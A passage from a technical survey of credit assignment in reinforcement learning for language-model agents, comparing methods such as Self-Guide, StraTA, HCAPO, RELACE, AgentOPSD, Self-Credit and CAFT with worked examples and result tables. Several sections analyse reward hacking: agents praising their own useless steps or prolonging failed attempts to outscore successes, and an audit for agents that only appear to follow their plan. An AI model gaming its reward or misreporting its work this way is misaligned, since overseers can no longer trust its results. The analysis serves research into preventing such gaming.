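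Wang and colleagues also tried Self-Guide with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that loosens the upper clipping limit and replaces groups in which all rewards are equal. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, DAPO alone reached 72.2%, and adding Self-Guide raised this to 78.1%. DAPO alone scored about 16 points higher than the full Self-Guide method with GRPO. Other settings may have differed between the experiments, but a better outcome-only algorithm is worth trying before adding self-scores.

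### Rewarding the labels too early

The schedule for λ matters most at the start. Wang and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.0% |
| Guidance, no reward for labels | 49.2% |
| Guidance, full reward from the first update | 39.7% |
| Guidance, delayed reward, no final decline | 53.2% |
| Guidance, full schedule | 56.3% |

Adding the labels to the reward from the first update erased more than half of the agent's gain from guidance. Starting at update 15 or 25 also did worse than waiting until update 40, though 25 did better than 15. This is what we'd expect if the early labels were poor and training on them reinforced their mistakes. The evidence for the final decline is much weaker, because the 3.1-point drop is about four tasks.

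Wang and colleagues tried to improve the early labels on ALFWorld by using Qwen3-32B to teach Qwen3-1.7B how to label steps before reinforcement learning began. The small model labelled each step using only the attempt up to that step, and the large model graded the label using the entire attempt, including the outcome. The small model's labels improved on these recorded attempts, but training became unstable when the labels were used as rewards. Using them only as guidance gave no lasting gain.

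Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the recorded attempts and the new situations that the agent reached as it learned. That is plausible, but the grading may also have contributed. The student scored about +0.8 for a label that matched the teacher's, +0.2 for one that was one category away and −0.8 for the opposite label. If it was unsure whether a step was positive or negative, its best answer was therefore neutral unless one of the two was more than 62.5% likely. The student would often have been this unsure, because the teacher graded with knowledge of later events that the student lacked. Neutral labels add nothing to the reward. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it shows that this distilled critic failed but not whether a stronger one could work.

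### When a praised failure beats a success

Suppose a success is worth 1 and λ is 1. An agent spends fifty steps on the egg task, labels every step positive and fails. It earns 50 × 0.1 = 5. Another attempt succeeds in ten steps, all labelled positive, and earns 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. If a group contains seven such failures and one such success, GRPO gives the success an advantage of −2.65 and each failure +0.38. These are the same advantages as in the earlier example of one success in eight, with the signs reversed.

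When λ is 1, a failure earns more than the ten-step success if its positive labels outnumber its negative ones by more than 20, so it doesn't need fifty positive labels in a row. Such a surplus is plausible for models that readily praise useless inventory checks, as those tested by Yao, Huang and colleagues did. In the fifty-step example, the failure earns more once λ passes just 0.25.

Whether this could happen in the actual experiments depends on the reward scale. Wang and colleagues describe the outcome reward as "typically 1 for task success and 0 otherwise". They built on verl-agent, the training code for GiGPO, and Feng and colleagues also use 1 for success and 0 for failure when they describe that method. But the Self-Guide code may have used a different value, and Wang and colleagues don't include it in their list of hyperparameters. If success was worth 10, the two attempts would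 earn 5 and 11, so the successful one would still get the higher reward.

Self-Guide allowed up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, 30 in ScienceWorld and 15 in WebShop, so the labels could add at most 5, 3 and 1.5 to the reward. On the 0-to-1 scale, even in WebShop, a failure with 15 positive labels would tie with a success in five steps, all labeled positive. Success rates rose in all three environments, so failures that matched or outscored successes can't have dominated training. Still, a developer who copies the method should check the reward scale first. Averaging the labels instead of adding them would keep their contribution between −0.1 and +0.1 and remove the incentive to take more steps.

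### Why verbal scores lack the protection of potential-based shaping

This problem arose long before language-model agents existed. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because every lap included a stretch towards the goal.

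The paper that Klassen presents, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identifies a form of extra reward that avoids this. It starts with a potential, Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, equal to 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a trajectory add up to

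[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The theorem also requires the final state to have a potential of zero, so the extra reward totals −Φ(s₀). Since this total is the same for every trajectory from the same start, the extra reward can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

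The made-up success probabilities from the egg example can serve as a potential, which is 0.40 with the egg in hand and 0.10 with the egg in the fridge. The agent loses 0.30 in reward when it puts the egg in the fridge and gets 0.30 back when it takes the egg out, so it gains nothing by repeating the two steps. This holds even if the potential is badly wrong, because an agent that gets too much reward for entering an overrated state loses the same excess when it leaves.

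Verbal scores have no such constraint. The agent could label taking the egg out positive and putting it back neutral, and earn 0.1 each time it repeated the two steps. It could also check its inventory repeatedly and label every check positive. Even sensible labels may not cancel out, because a small step forward and a large step back change the reward by the same 0.1.

Using a potential in Self-Guide, such as the model's estimate of its probability of success after each step, would have no effect if each attempt receives one total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so the potential would add the same −Φ(s₀) to each total, and GRPO would remove it by subtracting the group mean.

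A potential can help only if each step has its own return. The extra rewards from step t onwards add up to −Φ(sₜ), so the step's return becomes the outcome minus the potential of the state before that step. The potential then works as a baseline, like the predictor in PPO. In a related result, Wiewiora (2011) proved that an algorithm that learns a value for each action makes the same updates whether it receives the extra rewards or starts with the potential added to its initial values. Potential-based shaping in this sense sets the initial value estimates, which plain GRPO doesn't have.

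### Keeping the final potential

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, deliberately give up the guarantee. They train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. Each task has a program that compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and gives a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. They don't set the final potential to zero, so an attempt earns its outcome reward plus 0.25 × Φ(s_T).

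Adding step scores to the reward restores a training signal when every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues graded 192 attempts at versions of the database task, in 24 groups of eight. None earned the outcome reward, but the progress scores differed within every group.

The added reward is also bounded. A failure earns at most 0.25 and a success earns 1.25, so a failure always earns less than a success, however many steps it takes. The average reward can still favour a less reliable agent if its failures end closer to completion. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only if the two agents' success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

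They also point out that the weight has no effect in a group where every attempt fails, which has an awkward consequence for Self-Guide. In such a group, each attempt's reward is λ times its label total, S. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both of which are also proportional to λ, so λ cancels:

A = (λS − λ × mean S) / (λ × standard deviation of S) = (S − mean S) / standard deviation of S

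A weight of 0.01 therefore has practically the same effect as a weight of 1. Self-Guide raises the weight λ gradually, but the labels' influence grows gradually only in groups that contain both successes and failures. When every attempt fails, the labels determine the whole update as soon as λ rises above zero, unless something else, such as a penalty for invalid commands, gives the attempts different rewards. The same happens when every attempt succeeds, so the attempt with the most net praise gets the largest advantage even if it took twice as many steps.

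Hu and colleagues consider this safe in their own method because a program measures exact progress towards a known answer. A model's scores for its own steps have no such guarantee of accuracy. One remedy is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Feng and colleagues did in one version of GiGPO, so that a small weight stays small.

### A small penalty for unhelpful steps

*StraTA* uses self-critique more cautiously. The agent writes a plan at the start of each attempt and sees it again before every action. After the attempt, it lists the steps that neither followed the plan nor advanced the task. The list should therefore leave out useful detours and planned steps that didn't help.

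Xue and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward of each listed step and leave the others alone. This differs from Self-Guide in several ways that matter:

- The penalty applies to the individual step, so two steps in the same attempt can have different advantages.
- The agent can't earn anything by praising itself, and extra steps bring no extra reward.
- Training doesn't reward the text of the judgement, so a lenient judgement is not directly reinforced.
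- The model judges once per attempt instead of once per step, which adds very little computation.

Suppose two of eight equally long attempts succeed, each with a reward of 1. If the penalties are rare enough to leave the group's mean and standard deviation nearly unchanged, a listed step in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.50 instead of +1.73. In a failed attempt, it gets about −0.81 instead of −0.58, so the outcome still affects the advantage far more than the critique does.

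That changes when all eight attempts fail. If the agent lists a tenth of the steps and there are no other penalties, each listed step gets −3 and every other step gets +0.33. The size of the penalty cancels out, as λ does in Self-Guide. Xue and colleagues argue that the small weight lets self-judgement refine the outcome reward without overriding it, but these groups have no differences in outcome to refine.

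They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without the penalty to measure its effect. They also varied a second addition, which generates extra plans and keeps the ones that differ most from one another. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| Plans and penalty of 0.1 | 81.9 | 66.7 |
| Varied plans, no penalty | 87.9 | 64.6 |
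| Varied plans and penalty of 0.01 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Varied plans and penalty of 0.1 | 88.6 | 73.4 |
| Varied plans and penalty of 1 | 87.1 | 61.8 |

Without varied plans, the penalty of 0.1 added almost three points in each environment. With varied plans, it added 0.7 points on ALFWorld and 8.8 on WebShop. A penalty of 1 did worse than no penalty. At that size, a listed step in a successful attempt earns 0, the same as an ordinary step in a failed one, so a mistaken judgement can remove the step's credit for success.

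A penalty of 0.01 worked as well on WebShop as one of 0.1. The cancellation in groups of failures could explain this, but so could chance, since training runs seem to vary considerably. Xue and colleagues also kept the penalty at 0.1 and chose the plans from a larger pool of candidates. With twice as many candidates as needed, WebShop success was 56.6%, ten points lower than with no extra candidates. It was 69.1% with four times as many and 73.4% with eight times as many. It's hard to see why success would fall with a few extra candidates but rise with many. The paper gives a spread for each result, usually a point or less on WebShop, but several of the spreads for single task types are exactly zero. The spreads probably come from testing one trained model repeatedly, in which case they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The 8.8-point gain is encouraging, but confirming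 it would require repeated training runs.

### What an audit by another model can show

Xue and colleagues also checked the agent's judgements by giving GPT-5.5 the same judging instructions and comparing its answers with the agent's on 200 attempts from before training and 200 from update 50 of 150.

| | Before training | Update 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps judged | 2,640 | 1,944 |
| Accuracy: both models agree about the step | 72.6% | 90.1% |
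| Precision: steps listed by the agent that GPT-5.5 also lists | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Recall: steps listed by GPT-5.5 that the agent also lists | 74.1% | 89.2% |

Accuracy rises partly because the agent behaves better. The figures imply that GPT-5.5 listed about 62% of the steps before training and 31% at update 50, so by then a judge that never listed anything would have agreed with it on 69% of steps. This doesn't explain the whole rise, because Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, also increases from about 0.43 to 0.78.

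Precision matters most for training, because only listed steps are penalised, and it hardly changed. At both points, GPT-5.5 rated about one in five of the penalised steps acceptable. The agent's rate of listing acceptable steps fell from about 30% to 9%, but there were also fewer bad steps to list, so wrongly penalised steps remained about the same share of the total penalised.

All these figures measure agreement with GPT-5.5, and Xue and colleagues report no human check of its answers. Both models read the same history under the same instructions, so they can make the same mistake, such as dismissing a search that looked pointless but ruled out a wrong location. A model-judged audit is good for catching a critic that ignores its instructions or misses obvious loops, and it can show whether the critic's judgments are getting closer to a stronger model's. It can't establish that a listed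 step lowered the chance of success, which would require reruns with other actions, like those Liu, Kai and colleagues used to test PPO's critics.

A second audit looked for attempts in which the agent only appeared to follow its plan. GPT-5.5 read 200 attempts from each of ALFWorld and WebShop without seeing the agent's judgements. It suspected deception in 1.5% of the ALFWorld attempts and 3.0% of the WebShop attempts, and confirmed none. Even if GPT-5.5 never misses a case, the true rate in each environment could still be as high as about 1.5%, because it read only 200 attempts from each.

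## Using self-critique to divide up the outcome reward

A critique can also affect training without adding anything to the reward. Each attempt gets its usual GRPO advantage A from the outcome, and the critique only sets a weight for each step:

Aₜ = wₜ × A, with wₜ > 0

In the failed egg attempt, A is −0.58. A critique that identifies the fridge step, step 6, as the main mistake might give it a weight of 1.5 and taking the egg a weight of 0.5. Their advantages are then −0.87 and −0.29, so training discourages both steps, but step 6 more strongly.

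### What the outcome still decides

Because the weights are positive, every step of a failed attempt gets a negative advantage, even if the agent praised them all. Extra steps add no reward, so the agent has no reason to prolong an attempt. When every attempt in a group fails, the agent still learns nothing, but the critique can't determine the update on its own, as it can in Self-Guide and StraTA.

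Even with weighting, the critique can divide the credit wrongly. If the agent overrates inventory checks, a check in a successful attempt may get more credit than taking the egg. In a failed attempt, taking the egg still gets a negative advantage, because a positive weight can't change the advantage's sign.

More data won't correct a biased critique here either. Suppose the agent holds the egg and has a 0.40 chance of success, compared with 0.25 at the start. It can check its inventory or look around, and neither affects that chance. Both actions have an average advantage of about +0.35. With equal weights, their effects on training cancel, because the probabilities of the available actions must add up to one. If the critique gives checking its inventory a weight of 1.5 and looking around 0.5, the averages become +0.52 and +0.17, and training steadily shifts the agent towards checking. In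 states where the chance of success is below 0.25, the same weights shift it away from checking.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a principled way to choose the weight in 2019. Their method, hindsight credit assignment, compares how likely an action was before the outcome was known with how likely it looks afterwards. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, restate the general result for language agents. When the only reward is 1 for success, it reduces to Bayes' rule:

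h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here h is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the attempt succeeded. Suppose the agent takes the egg half the time in state s, and that doing so raises its chance of success from 0.25 to 0.40. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6, so the agent took the egg in 50% × 1.6 = 80% of the attempts that succeeded from that state. Putting the egg in the fridge lowers the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.10, so the ratio for that action is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25.

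The ratio also gives the ideal advantage, since Q − V = V × (ratio − 1). For taking the egg, this is 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.15, and for the fridge it is 0.40 × (−0.75) = −0.30, the same values as before. With enough visits to each state, a developer could find h by counting. Language agents rarely visit the same state often enough for this, so a model has to estimate h.

### How HCAPO estimates the ratio

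HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the agent itself to rescore each action with a successful ending in the prompt. It takes the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities, so that long actions aren't at a disadvantage, and then the fifth root, which brings the scores closer together. The agent doesn't write any new text for this, so rescoring takes only about 8.3% of training time.

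HCAPO then divides each score by the average score in the attempt. If three steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.4 and the ratios are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. HCAPO limits ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the steps end up with 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The limited ratio ρ multiplies the outcome reward R, discounted by 5% for each step that remained in an attempt of T steps:

Qₜ = ρₜ × 0.95^(T − t) × R

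Aₜ = A_attempt + (Qₜ − mean Q) / (standard deviation of Q)

HCAPO adds a second term to the GRPO advantage instead of multiplying it, but the outcome still determines whether that term can raise or lower the advantage. In successful attempts, HCAPO sets the term to zero whenever it would be negative. In failed attempts, R is zero, so Q is zero and the term can't be positive.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop tasks and 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 66.1% and 77.6% for GRPO. With the 1.5B model, HCAPO reached 68.5% and 87.0%, compared with GRPO's 56.8% and 72.8%. These gains are less certain than they look, because Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO results from the GiGPO paper instead of running GRPO themselves. Chakrabarti and Indurthi list stronger GRPO results from Cheng and colleagues, who got 75.0% on WebShop and 83.3% on ALFWorld with the 7B model.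 Compared with those results, HCAPO is eight points ahead on ALFWorld but slightly behind on WebShop. It is also behind on WebShop with the 1.5B model, where Cheng and colleagues' GRPO reached 71.4%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the critique. Suppose the average token probabilities of three actions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Taking the fifth root gives scores of 0.98, 0.87 and 0.87, and ratios of only 1.08, 0.96 and 0.96. If the best-rated action came three steps before the others, the discount would make its Q smaller than either of theirs. Even with the most extreme ratios HCAPO allows, the discount over eight steps outweighs the critique.

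The discount favours quick successes, so it could by itself explain why HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues varied the weight of the second term on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model. The success rate rose from 72.8% without the term to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as the weight increased to 0.2, 0.5 and 1. But removing the term removes both the discount and the critique. A better test would keep the term and set every ratio to 1, which would remove only the critique.

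### Predictable actions can get too much credit

The correct ratio divides an action's hindsight probability by the probability the agent gave that action before it knew the outcome. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the attempt. An action that was always likely can therefore score well even if the outcome provides no evidence in its favour. The table uses the same three scores as before, with invented prior probabilities, and treats the scores as ordinary probabilities for simplicity.

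| Step | Before the outcome | After adding the successful ending | Correct ratio | HCAPO's ratio before limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the microwave with the egg | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Open the cabinet that holds the egg | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Look around the kitchen | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |

HCAPO gives opening the right cabinet half as much credit as walking to the microwave, even though opening the cabinet became three times as likely and the walk became no more likely. Its baseline averages hindsight probabilities over different actions with a single outcome. Tan and colleagues justify this baseline by noting that an action's prior probability equals its average hindsight probability over all possible outcomes, which is true but describes a different average.

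The scores also undervalue preparatory steps. Tan and colleagues found that the model readily rated the final cleaning action in an ALFWorld task as useful but sometimes gave low scores to walking to a place or opening a container. To correct this, they averaged each step's Q with that of the next step. This raised the 7B model's ALFWorld success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the 1.5B model's rate rose by only 0.2 points.

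RELACE computes the missing prior. It scores each action with and without the ending in the prompt, divides the first score by the second, and uses the result to weight the returns that GiGPO compares between attempts in the same state. With the 1.5B model on WebShop, this reached 79.4%, compared with 75.8% using only the hindsight score and 73.8% for GiGPO. The 75.8% matches 97 successes in 128 tasks, which suggests a single run, and dividing by the prior gained only about five tasks. The result suggests that the prior helps but doesn't establish how much.

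The scores from RELACE also raise doubts about whether a prompt can produce a real hindsight probability. During the first 50 training updates, actions scored 0.92 on average in their original prompts and 0.28 once the ending was added. Knowing the ending should on average make the actions that led to it look more likely, because the ending contains information about them, so most of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar prompt. Dividing by the attempt's average removes any effect shared equally by all steps, but the unfamiliar prompt may lower some actions' scores more than others.

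*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate hindsight model to predict a hidden action from everything before and after it. It weights each action using the ratio of this model's probability for the action to the policy's. Removing this weighting lowered success on ALFWorld from 83.6% to 80.6%, a difference of about four tasks, and the WebShop score from 69.1 to 63.7. Training makes the hindsight prompt familiar to the model, but seeing all the later steps can inflate the ratio for a mistake. If the agent puts the egg in the fridge and later takes it out, the second action makes the first easy to guess, so the first gets a high ratio even though it didn't help.

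### Dividing the blame for a failure

In HCAPO, the critique can't distinguish the steps of a failed attempt, because every ratio multiplies a reward of zero. Taking the egg and putting it in the fridge both get Q = 0. In RELACE, the critique of failed steps also has no effect, although those steps can still get different credit because RELACE compares attempts within each state. In a group with one success and seven failures, the model's judgements affect the credit for steps in only one attempt.

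Bayes' rule can divide blame as well as credit. The ratio for a failed attempt is

h(a | s, failure) / π(a | s) = (1 − Q(s, a)) / (1 − V(s))

The ratio is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 for taking the egg and 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 for the fridge step. Multiplying the GRPO advantage of −0.58 by these ratios gives about −0.46 and −0.87, so the fridge step is penalized almost twice as much. The method has to weight the advantage, which is negative after a failure, because the reward is zero and weighting it would have no effect.

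AgentOPSD, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, weights the advantage in this way. Its critic is the agent's own model with a piece of advice in the prompt, such as useful subgoals for the type of task. The advice comes from a stored collection and is available only during training. For each action, AgentOPSD computes

e = log π(a | s, advice) − log π(a | s)

A positive e means the advice makes the action more likely. AgentOPSD treats this as evidence that the attempt will succeed and uses it to update a running estimate, p, which starts at the group's success rate. At each step, it adds e to the log-odds of p, log(p / (1 − p)), and older evidence loses 5% of its weight. Without this decay, p rises from 0.25 to 0.40 if the advice doubles the probability of taking the egg. If the advice then makes putting the egg in the fridge one-sixth as likely, p falls to 0.10.

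The steps that raised p most get more credit in a successful attempt, and those that lowered it most get more blame in a failed one. The weights have fixed limits and are always positive. If they ranged from 0.75 to 1.25, for example, taking the egg in the failed attempt would get an advantage of −0.43 at best. AgentOPSD can therefore reduce the penalty for a useful step but can't turn it into a reward. It also depends on the advice, since reading the advice may make the model less likely to take a good action that follows a different route.

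With Qwen2.5-7B, AgentOPSD reached 89.1% on ALFWorld and 79.7% on WebShop, compared with 81.2% and 72.6% for GRPO. Using e directly, without the running estimate, gave 82.8% on ALFWorld. When AgentOPSD gave the most weight to the steps that changed p most, regardless of whether the change agreed with the outcome, success fell to 80.5%, slightly below GRPO. This suggests that a critique should consider whether a step's effect agrees with the outcome as well as how important the step looks.

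Other results from the same experiments suggest that differences of two or three points could be chance. Changing the rate at which old evidence fades gave 87.5%, 82.0% and 85.2%, with no clear pattern. When Wang, Lu and colleagues reduced the critique's influence to 1%, which makes the method almost identical to GRPO, it still reached 83.6%. SDAR, an earlier method that uses the same advice differently, scored 82.8% on WebShop, higher than AgentOPSD.

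### Self-Credit compares citations across attempts

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gets its critique from the summaries that a long-running search agent already has to write. When the agent's context reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent summarises its progress, and the summary replaces the earlier history. The last line of the summary cites the decisive turns, "usually 2 to 5 turns, NEVER every turn". The agent also writes a summary after its final answer so that it can cite turns from the last part of the attempt.

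Self-Credit doesn't rely on the citations alone. It compares them across 16 attempts at the same question, after matching turns that did roughly the same thing. Two searches match if the documents they returned overlap by at least 60%, measured as the number they share divided by the number in either. Two page visits match if they opened the same document. Each cited turn then gets a weight:

| Outcome of this attempt | Which attempts cited a matching turn | Weight |
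|---|---|---|
| Success | At least two successes and no failures | 2.5 |
| Success | At least one success and one failure | 1 |
| Success | Only this success | 1.5 |
| Failure | At least two failures and no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Failure | Any other combination | 1 |

Turns the agent didn't cite keep a weight of 1, except for summaries and final answers, which count as cited in every successful attempt.

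In one of the paper's examples, the agent must find the date of death of Catherine, who came from Franco Silva's birthplace. Suppose four of the 16 attempts find the correct date, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The agent cites a search for Silva's birthplace in three successes and no failures, so in those successes the search gets 2.5 × 1.73 = +4.33. It cites a vague search for Catherine's death in two successes and five failures, so that search keeps the ordinary +1.73 and −0.58. It cites a search for Silva's obituary in four failures and no successes, so early in training that search gets 1.5 × −0.58 = −0.87.

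The comparison corrects a bias in the basic citation bonus. Suppose the agent makes the vague search in all 16 attempts and always cites it, although it never helps. Under GRPO, its advantages add up to zero. If every cited turn in a success had a weight of 1.5, they would add up to

4 × 1.5 × 1.73 − 12 × 0.58 = about +3.5

Training would reinforce the useless search only because the agent always cites it. With the comparison, the search is linked to both successes and failures, so its weight returns to 1 and the total is zero again.

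This works only if the agent cites the search in failures as well as successes, because Self-Credit counts citations, not how often the agent took the action. If the agent made the same search in every attempt but cited it only when it later found an answer it liked, the search could look like a cause of success. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, since opening a document depends on the search that found it.

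### Unchecked citations did not help the smaller model

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 747 BrowseComp-Plus questions and tested them on the other 83. The table gives accuracy in percent. SUPO is an earlier method in which the agent also writes summaries but every turn gets the same credit.

| Version | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| SUPO | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| Full Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |
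| No comparison across attempts | 28.9 | 41.0 |
| No penalty for repeated failures | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| No special rule for mixed outcomes | 31.3 | 41.0 |
| Comparison applied to all turns, without citations | 27.7 | 42.2 |
| Comparison applied to randomly cited turns | 32.5 | 38.6 |

SUPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO for judging the credit assignment, because it also uses summaries, which let an agent search for longer. The 8B model averaged 37.9 turns with Self-Credit and 10.8 with GRPO. Self-Credit gained 8.5 points over SUPO with the 8B model and 10.1 with the 32B model, compared with 12.9 and 13.7 over GRPO.

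For the 8B model, the agent's citations helped only when Self-Credit compared them across attempts. Without the comparison, accuracy was 28.9%, lower than with SUPO or random citations. The comparison also helped little when the citations were random, with accuracy at 32.5%. The 32B model seemed to benefit from its citations even without the comparison, reaching 41.0% compared with SUPO's 36.9%, and the comparison added another six points. On this evidence, a developer training a small model shouldn't give extra credit to the steps the model cites without checking them against other attempts.

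The penalty for repeated failures appears to matter most. Removing only this penalty hurt both models more than removing the whole comparison. Yin and colleagues report that without it, the 8B model searched excessively and failed to settle on an answer. This may be because the remaining rules increase the credit for searches in successful attempts by up to 2.5 times, but never increase the blame for searches in failed ones.

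The test has 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, and the standard error of a 40% score is about 5 points. The full method's results are averages over three runs, but most of the ablation scores match a whole number of correct answers, so they may come from single runs. The comparison adds about ten correct answers for the 8B model and five for the 32B model. The 8B model's large drop without the comparison is therefore fairly convincing, but the order of the weaker versions isn't.

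Self-Credit also did best in a separate test with Gemma4-E4B. It scored 39.2% on the text questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, while GRPO scored 34.3%. On xBench-DeepSearch, another set of research questions, Self-Credit scored 16.7%, while GiGPO, the best of the other methods, scored 12.0%.

Yin and colleagues checked the agent's citations against the searches that returned a document containing the answer. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the agent cites most of these searches and few others. The 8B model scored 58.1% and the 32B model 59.7%, compared with 41.4% and 43.1% for citing every turn. The scores were 69.3% and 71.7% when measured against the turns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged important.

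The two models' citations were about equally good by these measures, so citation quality doesn't explain why unchecked credit failed only with the smaller model. But the scores come from models trained with the full method, so they don't measure how good the 8B model's citations were at the start, or how rewarding every cited turn affected them. Finding the answer document is also only a rough measure of usefulness, because a search can help rule out a wrong person without returning that document.

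### A critic that knows the answer

*CriticSearch* (2025) uses a separate, frozen language model to judge each search, so it isn't self-critique. Zhang explains that the critic sees the entire attempt and the reference answer, and that CriticSearch converts the critic's judgements into rewards for individual turns. The critic can therefore recognise a useful search in a failed attempt, and the agent can't influence the judgements by changing how it writes about its own work. Because the critic is frozen, training can't make it more lenient.

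Giving the critic the answer can also bias its judgements. In the Catherine example, a critic told that the answer concerns Catherine of Genoa may dismiss a search that correctly ruled out another Catherine, or approve a lucky guess that the agent had no good reason to make. Training on these judgements then teaches the agent to search as if it had been told where the answer was.

In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tested CriticSearch with GPT-5.4-mini as the critic. On search questions, it raised accuracy from GRPO's 35.6% to 38.5% with Qwen3.5-2B and from 40.9% to 43.5% with Qwen3.5-4B. On WebShop, it lowered the 2B model's success rate from 42.5% to 39.2% but raised the 4B model's from 45.7% to 48.1%. Across search, WebShop and ALFWorld, its average gain was only 0.2 points for the 2B model and 2.2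 for the 4B model. The paper's own method, which uses a judge only to choose which steps to check by rerunning the task, gained 5.4 and 4.3 points.

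## Training on the text of the critique

A written critique can include the requirement that the step broke, the fact that the agent overlooked and a better action, all of which are missing from a score of −1 for putting the egg in the fridge. The reason for the low score matters because an agent that learns only to avoid the fridge will do worse on other ALFWorld tasks that require it, such as chilling a tomato.

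### Reflexion kept the critique in the prompt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used written critiques without changing the model's weights. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, then retries the same task with up to three past reflections in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a fixed rule made the agent stop and reflect when it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of retries, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

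Later experiments suggest that retrying accounts for part of such gains. *VRL-Bench* (2026) revisited Reflexion's experiments and found that an agent without access to reflections still improved from 36% to 50% over repeated attempts. In *DecompGym* (2026), where agents design algorithms for optimisation problems, one retry fixed 94 of 119 failures with a reflection and 67 without. With ten attempts, the reflecting agents' lead shrank from 27 problems to seven. Those agents also saw their previous program, which may explain some of the lead.

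Reflexion's lessons also last only as long as they stay in the prompt. To make them permanent, training has to change the weights.

### How CAFT turns a critique into training data

In Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, a student model attempts each training task 16 times. A critic then labels every step and, for the incorrect ones, adds a one-sentence critique and a corrected action. Fine-tuning uses these as examples, each with a context and a text that the student should learn to produce. For the egg task, they would look like this:

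| Step | Context | Text to learn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, correct | The task and the history before step 3 | Take the egg | 0.1 |
| 6, incorrect | The task, the history before step 6, the action "put the egg in the fridge", and a message that a coach has flagged it | "I put the egg in the fridge, which cools it, but the task needs a hot egg." Go to the microwave | 1 |

Training minimises

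loss = − Σ w × log π(text to learn | context)

where w is the weight. The mistake stays in the context but is never part of the text to learn, so the student doesn't practise making it. The correction is what the agent should have done instead of the mistake. It isn't a way to recover, which at this point would mean taking the egg out of the fridge first.

Correct steps get a low weight because they are much more common, and at a higher weight the student would mostly learn to copy itself. Raising the weight to 0.5 lowered the scores of two students by 5.6 and 7.2 points. Leaving out the correct steps lowered the score of one of them by 7.1 points. At least in the customer-service tasks described below, the critic also marks which steps matter to the outcome, and Zeng and colleagues discard the rest. That rule would remove a useless inventory check from the data, so the student would not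 learn to copy it.

After training, the agent works without a coach and doesn't write critiques. Learning to explain mistakes therefore helps only if it also improves how the agent chooses actions.

### Critiques helped more than corrections

Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT on a 1,000-product version of WebShop and on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer, uses tools to change bookings or orders, and must follow a written company policy. The critic was always Gemma 4 31B. The table gives success rates in percent. "Action only" means training on the corrected action with the mistake removed from the context. The methods in the last three columns keep the mistake in the context.

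| Environment | Student | Untrained | Action only | Critique | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 65.3 |
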